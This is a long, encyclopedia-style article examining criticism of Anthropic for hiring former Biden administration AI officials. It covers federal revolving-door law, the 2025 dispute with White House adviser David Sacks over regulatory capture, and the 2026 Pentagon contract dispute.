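# Criticism of Anthropic for hiring Biden administration AI officials, and the revolving-door debate

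## The officials, the jobs they took and the rules on leaving government

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to concentrate on AI safety. By May 2025 it was worth about $60 billion, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. In early 2025, three people who had shaped AI policy under President Joe Biden began working with the company: Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra as employees, and Ben Buchanan as an outside adviser. The hires annoyed officials in the new Trump administration, and a long argument followed about what Anthropic was getting from them and whether anyone had done anything wrong.

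This sort of move is part of what people in Washington call the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that the government regulates or buys from. The practice is old and common enough that the Congressional Research Service published a guide to the law on it, *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* (2014).

### Three careers

Kelly came to AI from economic policy. She was a special assistant to the president at the White House National Economic Council, and her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), describes her as a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its provisions on competition, privacy and workers. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on the order from the beginning. The order led to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department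 body set up to test advanced AI models. Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left on February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office. His administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year.

Kelly joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, so the gap between the two jobs was under eight weeks. Her title is Head of Beneficial Deployments, a role quite different from lobbying. When she wrote about the company for Fortune that December, she focused on its work with non-profits (Kelly, 2025).

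Chhabra's new job is much closer to his old one. From 2021 to 2025 he was coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. He led the development of US policy on export controls and on investment into and out of the country, and ran diplomacy with allies on both, according to his biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Much of this work was aimed at China's access to semiconductors and AI. At Anthropic he is head of national security policy. His exact start date is not on record, but he was there by May 30, 2025, when Albergotti named him among the hires. In February 2026 he still held the title and was also a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover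 Institution* (2026).

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, at first on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He was special adviser on AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). His job was to coordinate the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, covers the small White House team that moved early to control chip exports. Albergotti called him a key architect of the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

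His link to Anthropic is the loosest of the three. He is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who has advised the company "on safety and other issues," according to Albergotti, who did not report the terms or when the work began.

The company had other staff from politics. Albergotti listed the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan as people who had worked for Republicans, but The Daily Beast described Merkel as Biden's liaison to the Senate from January 2024 to January 2025. Either he has worked for both parties or one of the accounts is wrong.

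### The testing agreements of August 2024

The closest dealing on record between these officials and their later employer is an agreement that Kelly's institute signed with Anthropic while she ran it. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced this memorandum of understanding and another with OpenAI. Under each, the institute would receive access to the company's major new models before and after release, and the two would jointly research how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST's announcement, gives these terms and quotes Kelly calling the agreements "an important milestone."

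Neither agreement was legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement mentions no payment or license, and it describes the same arrangement for Anthropic as for OpenAI, its largest rival, which weakens the argument that Kelly was doing one company a favor.

The Daily Beast's item and a more hostile Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, both list Kelly among the Biden officials at Anthropic. Neither mentions the agreements or alleges that she handled them improperly, and Albergotti's article doesn't either. None of the three gives the date when Kelly and Anthropic first discussed a job, which would matter most here. She joined the company about seven months after the announcement, a gap short enough to raise the question of when those discussions began, but not evidence of the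 answer.

### Four different charges

Critics of the hires tend to run several complaints together. There are four, and each would need its own kind of proof.

One criticism is that Anthropic is partisan, a political opponent of the Trump administration that has given Democrats a base to work from. The Daily Beast joked that the Democrats now "have their own AI company." An unnamed former Trump official told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic was "a safe haven for Biden officials."

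The charge of regulatory capture is about the company's motives much more than party. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, for example by shutting out new competitors. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Sacks was responding to an essay on AI risk by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. His accusation did not depend on the hires, but they fit it easily because people who have written rules know how to get new ones written.

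A more serious accusation is that officials served a future employer while they were still in office. It is the only one of the four that alleges misconduct in government, and proving it would require evidence about decisions made before 2025. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) gives the fullest version. It describes a Biden adviser bringing in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Both the adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit that a major Anthropic investor funded.

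The last worry is that the company is buying future influence by paying for the officials' contacts and a warm welcome if their party returns to power. This worry applies even if the officials behaved perfectly well in office. Albergotti, who was not attacking the company, wrote that Anthropic "may be better positioned when the next president takes office." He meant its whole strategy of opposing the White House, but the idea also applies to hiring.

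Federal law allows the conduct described in the first two charges, hiring from only one party and lobbying for rules that suit the company. The law on leaving government addresses a narrower problem, former officials using their old positions to get something from their former colleagues.

### What the criminal law forbids

The main statute is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law. It restricts what former executive branch officials may do in their new jobs, mainly by limiting when they can contact the government on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it. It does not forbid them from taking a job with a company they used to deal with.

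The longest restriction is permanent. It bars former executive branch employees of any rank from making such a contact with any federal department, agency or court about a "particular matter" they worked on personally and substantially as employees. It applies only if the matter involved a specific party, such as one named company, when they worked on it, and if the United States is a party to the matter or has a direct and substantial interest in it.

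An investigation of one company, or a contract with one, meets that last condition because it involves a specific party. A rule for an entire industry ordinarily does not, even though the statute lists rulemaking as a particular matter. The permanent bar would therefore probably not stop an official who helped write the AI diffusion rule from arguing about it with federal officials on a company's behalf. The institute's memorandum with Anthropic seems much more likely to be covered, although its non-binding form leaves some room for dispute. If the bar applies, Kelly could never press the government about that memorandum on Anthropic's behalf.

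A two-year bar for supervisors covers the same kind of matter with specific parties, even if the official was not personally involved. It applies if the matter was pending under the official's responsibility during their last year in government and the official knew or should have known this.

Senior officials also face a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving office during which they may not lobby or contact certain parts of government. For senior staff it lasts one year, during which they may not contact their former department or agency about any matter on which they want official action, whether or not they ever worked on it. This ban covers more subjects than the permanent bar but far fewer offices, since it applies only to the former workplace. The head of the Office of Government Ethics may narrow it further by treating a bureau as separate from its parent department, but may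 not divide the Executive Office of the President in this way. For a "very senior" group, which includes the vice president and the highest-paid White House staff, the period is two years and the ban also covers contact with top appointees across the executive branch.

The statute sorts officials into these groups by their pay and the legal provision under which they were appointed, so a senior title alone does not show which group someone belonged to. The published biographies of Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan include neither fact, and saying that a particular cooling-off period applied to any of them would be a guess. The permanent and two-year bars apply to executive branch employees of every rank.

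None of these restrictions stops a former White House or Commerce official from lobbying Congress. Former senior staff may approach departments where they never worked, unless the permanent or two-year bar covers the matter. Former officials may also share purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts, an exception useful to an AI company.

The widest gap in the rules is behind-the-scenes advice, which Section 207 prohibits only in a few cases: certain trade and treaty negotiations, work for foreign governments or political parties, and contracts with an agency where the person had worked on loan from a private employer. Otherwise, a former official can plan a lobbying campaign, identify the people who matter and write the talking points, as long as someone else delivers them.

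### Biden's pledge and its repeal

Presidents have tried to narrow these gaps with ethics pledges. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) covers their history. *Executive Order 13989* (2021), which President Biden signed on his first day in office, required every full-time political appointee to sign a pledge.

It added three restrictions to those in the statute for people leaving government. Senior appointees accepted a cooling-off period of two years instead of one, and had to stay away from senior White House staff as well as their old agency. For one year, they could not do lobbying work in support of contacts they were barred from making themselves. This addressed the advice gap, though they could still give general background from their own expertise. No appointee could act as a registered lobbyist toward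 senior executive branch officials for two years or until the end of the administration, whichever came later.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked Biden's executive order on AI. He did not replace it with a pledge of his own, although he had imposed one in his first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*.

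It is less clear whether the repeal freed people who had already signed the pledge. The pledge was a contractual commitment, and the repeal has no clause releasing them. But only the federal government could enforce it, through procedures set out in the order Trump had revoked. Kelly left her post sixteen days after the repeal. No published account establishes which of the three had signed, or whether anyone in government considered them bound after the repeal.

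### A worked example

The table shows how the rules would apply to an invented official during her first year out of government. She ran an AI testing office at the Commerce Department, earned enough to count as senior, personally negotiated a testing contract with one AI company, and then went to work for that company. The right-hand column assumes that Biden's pledge bound her and was still in force.

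| What she wants to do | Section 207 | Biden's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ask any federal agency to ease the contract | Forbidden permanently | No change |
| Urge her old department to loosen an industry-wide rule | Forbidden for one year | Forbidden for two years |
| Make the same case to senior White House staff | Allowed | Forbidden for two years |
| Make the same case to a senator | Allowed | Allowed |
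| Draft a colleague's letter to her old department about the rule | Allowed | Forbidden for one year |
| Explain to her employer how such rules generally get made | Allowed | Allowed |

Without the pledge, she can write the letter and a colleague can take it to her old department the next day. A company could comply with the law and still keep most of what made her worth hiring. Most of the future influence that critics say such hires buy would therefore be legal.

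Albergotti, the Daily Beast and the Washington Examiner's article on Anthropic's donors describe no contact between the former officials and the government that section 207 clearly forbids. The closest is a claim by Albergotti's unnamed source that Buchanan had opposed the Trump administration's plan to let Gulf states buy advanced chips. Albergotti did not report whom Buchanan had objected to or whether he was speaking for Anthropic at the time, which are the facts that matter under the statute.

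## White House complaints in 2025 and Anthropic's reply

The hires became a public issue on May 30, 2025, when Albergotti, citing one unnamed person, reported that Trump officials had complained about them at a recent White House meeting. The officials singled out Kelly and Chhabra. The White House also disliked Anthropic's lobbying of Congress against the state-law moratorium, a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It also objected to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic declined to comment.

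White House officials objected to Buchanan's opposition to the Gulf chip deal, which let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips in the expectation of Gulf investment in return. The deal reversed part of the AI diffusion rule. Officials therefore had a more concrete grievance than party loyalty, because they were undoing Buchanan's policy while he advised a company that also wanted strict chip controls.

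The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, went much further at about the same time. The hosts treated the hires as part of a plan for "global AI governance." They said the plan involved Anthropic, the foundation Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk. There were real financial links, as Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna. The hosts also claimed that these groups were working with the Biden administration to put AI under government control and use it to spread left-wing values.

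Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Anthropic had almost certainly just hired good people who were available, as employers in Washington do whenever a president leaves office. He also pointed out that Amodei wanted the US to stay ahead of China and had never asked for a pause in AI development. When California considered an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic pressed for a weaker version and got it, but still didn't endorse the bill.

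Mowshowitz is very worried about AI risk, and he usually criticizes Anthropic for asking for too little regulation. His explanation of the hires is a plausible guess. It is also consistent with a milder suspicion, that Anthropic liked these people's views as well as their experience. That is probably true, since a company that favors export controls has little reason to hire an export-control specialist who doesn't.

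By September the complaint had turned to federal contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, had approved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as AI suppliers in August. The former Trump official who called Anthropic a safe haven for Biden's people told the Washington Examiner that the company was campaigning against the administration's policies while seeking its business. The official said any firm still "propping up Biden-era policies" needed serious scrutiny before it got access to national security work.

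Later that month the Wall Street Journal profiled Amodei. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) reports that, according to the Journal's sources, Sacks took the three hires as a sign that Anthropic would not align with his agenda. He was right, although he could have concluded the same from the lobbying against the moratorium. Amodei told the Journal that the company's aims had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it.

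### The October exchange

On Monday, October 13, Jack Clark shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, which he had given as a speech at The Curve conference. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced long extracts in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and wrote that he was "deeply afraid." Part of his evidence was that Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes seemed to act as though it knew what it was. On policy, he asked only that people in the industry tell the public what worried them, listen to the response and work out a solution from there.

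Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He did not mention the Biden hires.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a friendly reply on X, he wrote that Anthropic's work with startups had persuaded it that simple transparency rules would help them, especially with a size threshold to protect small firms. He said such rules should be federal and offered to work with Sacks on them.

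On Wednesday, Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) took Anthropic's side in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, describing the post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. "Nothing could be further from the truth," Sacks replied on Thursday (Fortune, 2025), noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said it was Anthropic whose strategy was to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*).

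Sacks backed this up with examples, which Crypto News Navigator summarized. Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and endorsed Kamala Harris for president. Anthropic had published op-eds against the moratorium and the administration's chip export strategy, and had hired several former Biden officials to manage its policy work. Sacks told the company not to complain to the press about being a target when "all we've done is articulate a policy disagreement."

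Amodei (2025) responded to both posts on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He wrote that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations. He said Anthropic chose people for "expertise, integrity, and competence," had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and had an advisory council that included senior former Trump officials. He also listed the company's government work, praised Trump's AI Action Plan and quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. He said Anthropic had objected to only one provision of the budget bill, the moratorium, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

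### How partisan was the company?

Amodei's own politics are fairly clear. He endorsed Harris and, according to the Washington Examiner, gave more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees. The newspaper's headline figure of $174 million is weaker evidence, because nearly all of it came from investors and board members. Moskovitz alone gave $38 million to a group supporting Harris. Amodei gave about 0.12% of the total.

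Amodei's donations don't distinguish him from his main rival either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign and had once compared Trump to Hitler. Unlike Amodei, Altman later praised Trump in public.

The staff are a better test of whether Anthropic's hiring was bipartisan. The Daily Beast was right about Benjamin Merkel, and Albergotti was wrong to give him as one of two examples of Republican staff. Anthropic (2026) stated in a lobbying disclosure that Merkel had spent twelve years in the office of Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, and then a year as Biden's liaison to the Senate. The staff list that the White House (2024) sent to Congress that July confirms the second job. Mowshowitz had repeated Albergotti's claim in his reply to the podcast, so half of his evidence for bipartisan hiring was also wrong.

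The other example, Mary Croghan, did work at the housing department and the White House during Trump's first term, according to Legilist, which compiles lobbying disclosures. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* adds that she was a senior Republican aide on the House Judiciary Committee, and that Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, came from Biden's Justice Department. By the third quarter of 2025, the team also included Jared Powell, a former chief of staff to Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to Legis1. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* later reported that Harrison Fields, a deputy press secretary in Trump's White House until August 2025, had begun consulting for Anthropic that year.

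The table gives the political background of the people whom reporters or lobbying records connect with Anthropic in 2025.

| Person | Earlier political work | Worked for |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House, Commerce Department | Democrats |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Democrats |
| Ben Buchanan (adviser) | White House | Democrats |
| Benjamin Merkel | Senator Murray's office, White House | Democrats |
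| Rachel Appleton | Senate Judiciary Committee, Justice Department | Democrats |
| Sarah Heck | Obama administration | Democrats |
| Mary Croghan | First Trump administration, House Judiciary Committee | Republicans |
| Jared Powell | Representative McMorris Rodgers's office | Republicans |
| Harrison Fields (consultant) | Trump White House press office | Republicans |

Six of the nine had worked for Democrats, including everyone on the list who had held a senior job in AI policy. The list is surely incomplete, and it may overrepresent Democrats because a reporter looking for Biden officials will find more of them. Amodei's claim to have hired from both parties is still true, but he gave no proportions and did not name the former Trump officials on the advisory council. Outside advisers are weaker evidence of a company's politics than employees are, which applies to both Buchanan and the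 former Trump officials.

Heck's promotion is the most awkward fact for Anthropic. In June 2025, after months of searching, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but it called off the hire and promoted Heck, who was already on the staff, according to The Information. The earlier hires had already annoyed the White House, so putting a Republican in that post would have been an easy way to make peace. Anthropic may have had a good reason to prefer Heck, but a firm that mainly wanted to please whoever held power would probably have hired the Republican.

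Anthropic's work with the federal government makes it hard to see the company as part of a resistance movement. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes for national security. The company offered Claude, its main product, to federal agencies for $1, and its partners ran the model on classified networks. Sacks himself cited the government's approval of Claude to show that nobody was persecuting the company.

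Anthropic's disagreements with the White House didn't closely follow party lines either. Nearly every Republican senator voted to drop the moratorium, and Amodei could cite the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies against chip sales to China. The evidence supports the partisanship charge only in part. Anthropic's chief executive favored Democrats, and its best-known policy hires in early 2025 came from a Democratic administration, but the evidence doesn't show that the company took positions because Democrats held them.

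Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made a related criticism that fits the hires better. In remarks Mowshowitz quoted, Krishnan complained that AI safety organizations lacked "a broad range of intellectual diversity." He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why Open Philanthropy and similar funders supported most of the people who forecast AI progress. Krishnan was talking about safety groups in general, but Anthropic already favored the model testing and chip controls that its three Biden recruits had worked on. It hired people who agreed with it, and most of them had worked for Biden because it was his administration that adopted those policies.

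### SB 53 and the charge of capture

The charge of regulatory capture depends on how the rules Anthropic wanted would affect its competitors. The best test in 2025 was SB 53, a California bill the company endorsed after the moratorium failed. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols for their most advanced models. Amodei wrote that it exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

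Anthropic's own revenue was then about $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold, so the bill applied to Anthropic but exempted almost any startup that might challenge it. In regulatory capture, by contrast, a big company usually accepts a cost it can easily afford because smaller rivals have to pay it too. 404 Media, which was skeptical of both sides, considered the exemption the more substantive part of Amodei's argument and noted that Anthropic had not supported the bill until it contained the exemption. Sacks had praised SB 53 as a good candidate for a national framework the week before his post, according to Mowshowitz.

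Amodei also argued that hurting startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were customers. This is less convincing than the point about the revenue threshold because it doesn't address startups that compete with Anthropic. A startup that builds an app on Claude brings Anthropic money, but one that trains its own model may take customers away, so Anthropic could want the first kind to prosper and the second to fail.

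Sacks has a better case on the moratorium. Complying with many different state laws costs money, which is a far greater burden for a firm with ten employees than for one with thousands. Axios' *New AI battle* reported the White House's argument that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos. By helping to defeat the moratorium, Anthropic left states free to pass laws that might not exempt small companies. Clark also wrote that SB 53 would produce "valuable evidence for future rules at the federal level," so a suspicious reader could see it as the first step toward heavier regulation.

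Anthropic replied that it wanted one federal standard and opposed the ten-year moratorium on state regulation because it would have blocked state action without putting anything in its place. The moratorium would have benefited every large developer, including Anthropic, which weakens the idea that the company was acting only in its own interest.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills is the weakest part of the post. States considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and passed about 100, by Albergotti's count. Anthropic spent only about $720,000 on federal lobbying that year, according to Legilist. Federal disclosures don't cover state lobbying, so this figure can't disprove the claim. But Mowshowitz could recall only one state bill that Anthropic had ever endorsed outright, SB 53, and he thought the company would oppose the great majority of the others if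 asked.

Albergotti (2025) understood Sacks to be claiming mainly that talk of AI safety is just a commercial tactic, and called this a convenient line for people who want faster development. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that Anthropic's people were obviously sincere. But a rule can protect its backers from competition even if they sincerely believe in it. Sacks relied on this distinction in March 2026, when, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological but continued to call its strategy regulatory capture. He was still attacking its proposals that August, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026).

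The Biden hires add little to the accusation of regulatory capture. Sacks's post making that accusation was about state laws and startups, and none of the three officials, Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan, had made a career in state legislation. None of them is among the eight in-house lobbyists Legilist lists for Anthropic between 2024 and early 2026. They may have given advice in private, which lobbying disclosures wouldn't show. But a company hoping to capture federal regulators in 2025 needed allies in the Trump administration, and these hires antagonized officials there.

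Export controls are the one area where the hires' expertise clearly overlaps with Anthropic's commercial interests. Chhabra and Buchanan knew the subject thoroughly, and limits on chip sales to China hold back Chinese competitors. But the limits help every American AI developer, including the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and Amodei wrote that no other leading AI company had done the same.

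### Sacks's own interests

Several commentators thought Sacks was an odd person to make the charge. He is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, and he was serving as a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep outside jobs. Gizmodo mocked him for worrying about every regulatory capture except his own. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that a handful of people from a few investors and technology companies held every key AI post in government and used their position to lecture others about capture. That was an exaggeration, but Axios also noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. It raised a similar question about Anthropic, which was raising billions of dollars to build the technology it said people should fear.

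Criticism of Sacks continued in 2026, when the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* accused him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in AI and crypto. Federal law ordinarily forbids officials, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers that let him do the job anyway. A valid waiver makes such work legal but does not remove the financial interest. Sacks has denied using the job to enrich himself.

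Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, because the effect of SB 53's revenue threshold on startups doesn't depend on who complains about it. But his position matters to the wider revolving-door debate because he had moved from industry into government. He was helping to make policy for an industry in which he had built his career as an investor, while Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan had already given up their power over federal policy when they began working with Anthropic.

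## The Pentagon dispute and the claims about Biden's AI policy, early 2026

The three hires returned to the news in early 2026 because of a dispute over a military contract that had little to do with them. The Pentagon wanted a long-term deal to keep using Claude, which the military had already used in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, Amodei's reasons were that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI made possible.

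The talks failed on Friday, February 27. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War," his administration's name for the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he would declare the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Hours later, OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had refused. Axios' account does not mention Kelly, Chhabra or Buchanan, although Anthropic's head of national security policy probably had some part in the talks.

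That Sunday, March 1, Sacks brought the hires back into the dispute. Someone had recirculated a 2024 clip of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describing a Biden administration plan to control the AI industry. Sacks replied "True" on X and invited readers to "guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work" once the administration ended, giving Anthropic as the answer. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a project of the conservative Media Research Center.

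In October, Sacks had listed the hires among several signs that the company was a political foe. The new post implied the more serious charge that officials had planned to hand AI to a few protected companies and had then gone to work for one of them. That charge depends on whether Andreessen's account is accurate and whether it involves these three people.

### What Andreessen said he heard

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, including Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. In December 2024 he told Bari Weiss, on her podcast *Honestly*, that Biden officials had described AI as "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government." He said the government would shield those companies from competition and tell them what to do, and that officials had warned his firm not to fund AI startups at all.

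Andreessen did not name these officials, and TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whom he had met or how the others in the room would remember it. The best clue comes from a podcast he recorded in July 2024 with his partner Ben Horowitz, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes at length. They said they had met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, among others. They had not met Biden. These were probably the same meetings, since Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* dates the decisive one to spring 2024.

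Each of the three hires worked somewhere below one of those officials. Chhabra was on Sullivan's National Security Council staff, Kelly's institute belonged to Raimondo's department, and Buchanan worked in the White House that Zients ran. But none of these accounts places Kelly, Chhabra or Buchanan at a meeting with Andreessen or attributes the remark to any of them. MRC Free Speech America nevertheless told its readers that the officials behind the plan had since gone to Anthropic, and cited only Sacks.

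The claims also grew stronger over time. In the July podcast's version, the officials believed that only a few firms would be able to field the biggest models, a reasonable forecast given what such models cost to train. In November, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the officials had said of new startups, "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen." A month later he told Weiss that the government meant to wrap the chosen companies in a "cocoon." He may have been more candid after the election. But predicting that small firms will fail is very different from deciding to ban them, and Andreessen was already inclined to hear a ban. He had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, well before the meetings.

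Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three favored, contradicted Andreessen. He told Weiss that he had been in rooms with the administration and other AI companies and had never heard of such a plan, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Altman had an obvious reason to deny it, but he was also well placed to know, because the government could hardly have organized an industry around two or three companies without telling them. He said in the same interview, covered in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, that he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier of AI.

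When Ezra Klein asked Buchanan about Andreessen's claim in a March 2025 interview, Buchanan avoided a direct yes or no, according to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*. That summary does not quote his answer, so it is weak evidence for either side. If Buchanan was not at the meeting, he could not have given an honest yes or no about what someone else said there.

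The administration's stated policy was the opposite of the one Andreessen described. In January 2024 Lael Brainard, who ran the National Economic Council, held a meeting on how to keep AI markets competitive and create "opportunities for small businesses and new entrants," according to the *Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Participants worried about how few companies controlled critical inputs such as chips. Kelly was still on the council's staff at the time, which makes her an unlikely author of a plan to end competition.

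A public readout can't rule out a private plan. Biden's executive order also required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work to the government, which some critics expected to discourage newcomers. Rules can favor big companies even if no one has promised them protection. But Andreessen described something that went far beyond reporting requirements, and TechCrunch noted that the administration did nothing as drastic in public.

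Andreessen had his own stake in how people remembered Biden's policy. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and he and his wife were early investors in Weiss's publication, The Free Press, as its *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* disclosed. By the time Sacks endorsed his story, White House officials and Republican aides considering moves on AI were regularly calling Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

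He probably heard someone senior say that the AI industry would end up as a few companies. The only evidence that there was a plan is one man's recollection, and no evidence connects the three hires to it.

### Capture without the motive

Sacks made a more careful argument on the *All-In* podcast on March 27, after he had left his job as White House AI adviser to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. He complained that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models," under which companies would need approval to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America published the remarks.

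He argued that even if the motive was ideological, the effect was still capture, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome." He called this a philosophical objection.

This is a much better argument than the March 1 post, because readers can assess it by looking at what each rule requires, without guessing at Anthropic's motives. Requiring a license to release models could keep an American startup out of the market, particularly if the rule applied to small developers, but requiring one to sell chips abroad probably couldn't. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had backed, did not require developers to get permission for anything.

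Sacks's definition is also very broad. If any rule that big companies can bear more easily than small ones counts as capture, whatever its purpose, then much ordinary safety regulation does too. He may be right that such rules are a bad idea for AI, but a disagreement about policy is no reason to think that Anthropic or its recruits behaved improperly.

### The Georgetown documents

On April 17 the Washington Examiner published its version of the accusation that officials served a future employer, based on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The article connects Buchanan to Anthropic in four steps:

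1. Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. His stake reportedly grew to about $500 million. In 2025 he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.
2. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz's money supports, gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. This was almost all of the center's funding.
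3. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there he recruited Buchanan, who ran the center's work on AI and cybersecurity, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits.
4. Buchanan helped to restrict exports of the best chips to China. Shortly after Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to his administration urging it to keep the controls.

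The article doesn't mention that Buchanan went on to advise Anthropic, the connection that would make this a revolving-door story. Buchanan is the only one it names of the "staff" Matheny brought in, and it doesn't mention Kelly or Chhabra.

The individual steps look sound, but they only show that Anthropic and CSET had a funder in common, not that Buchanan had a tie to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET began in 2019, before Anthropic had raised any money, so the foundation can't have started funding the center for the company's sake. Anthropic was also brand new when Buchanan entered the White House in 2021, so it is very unlikely that he started shaping policy for a firm he would be advising four years later.

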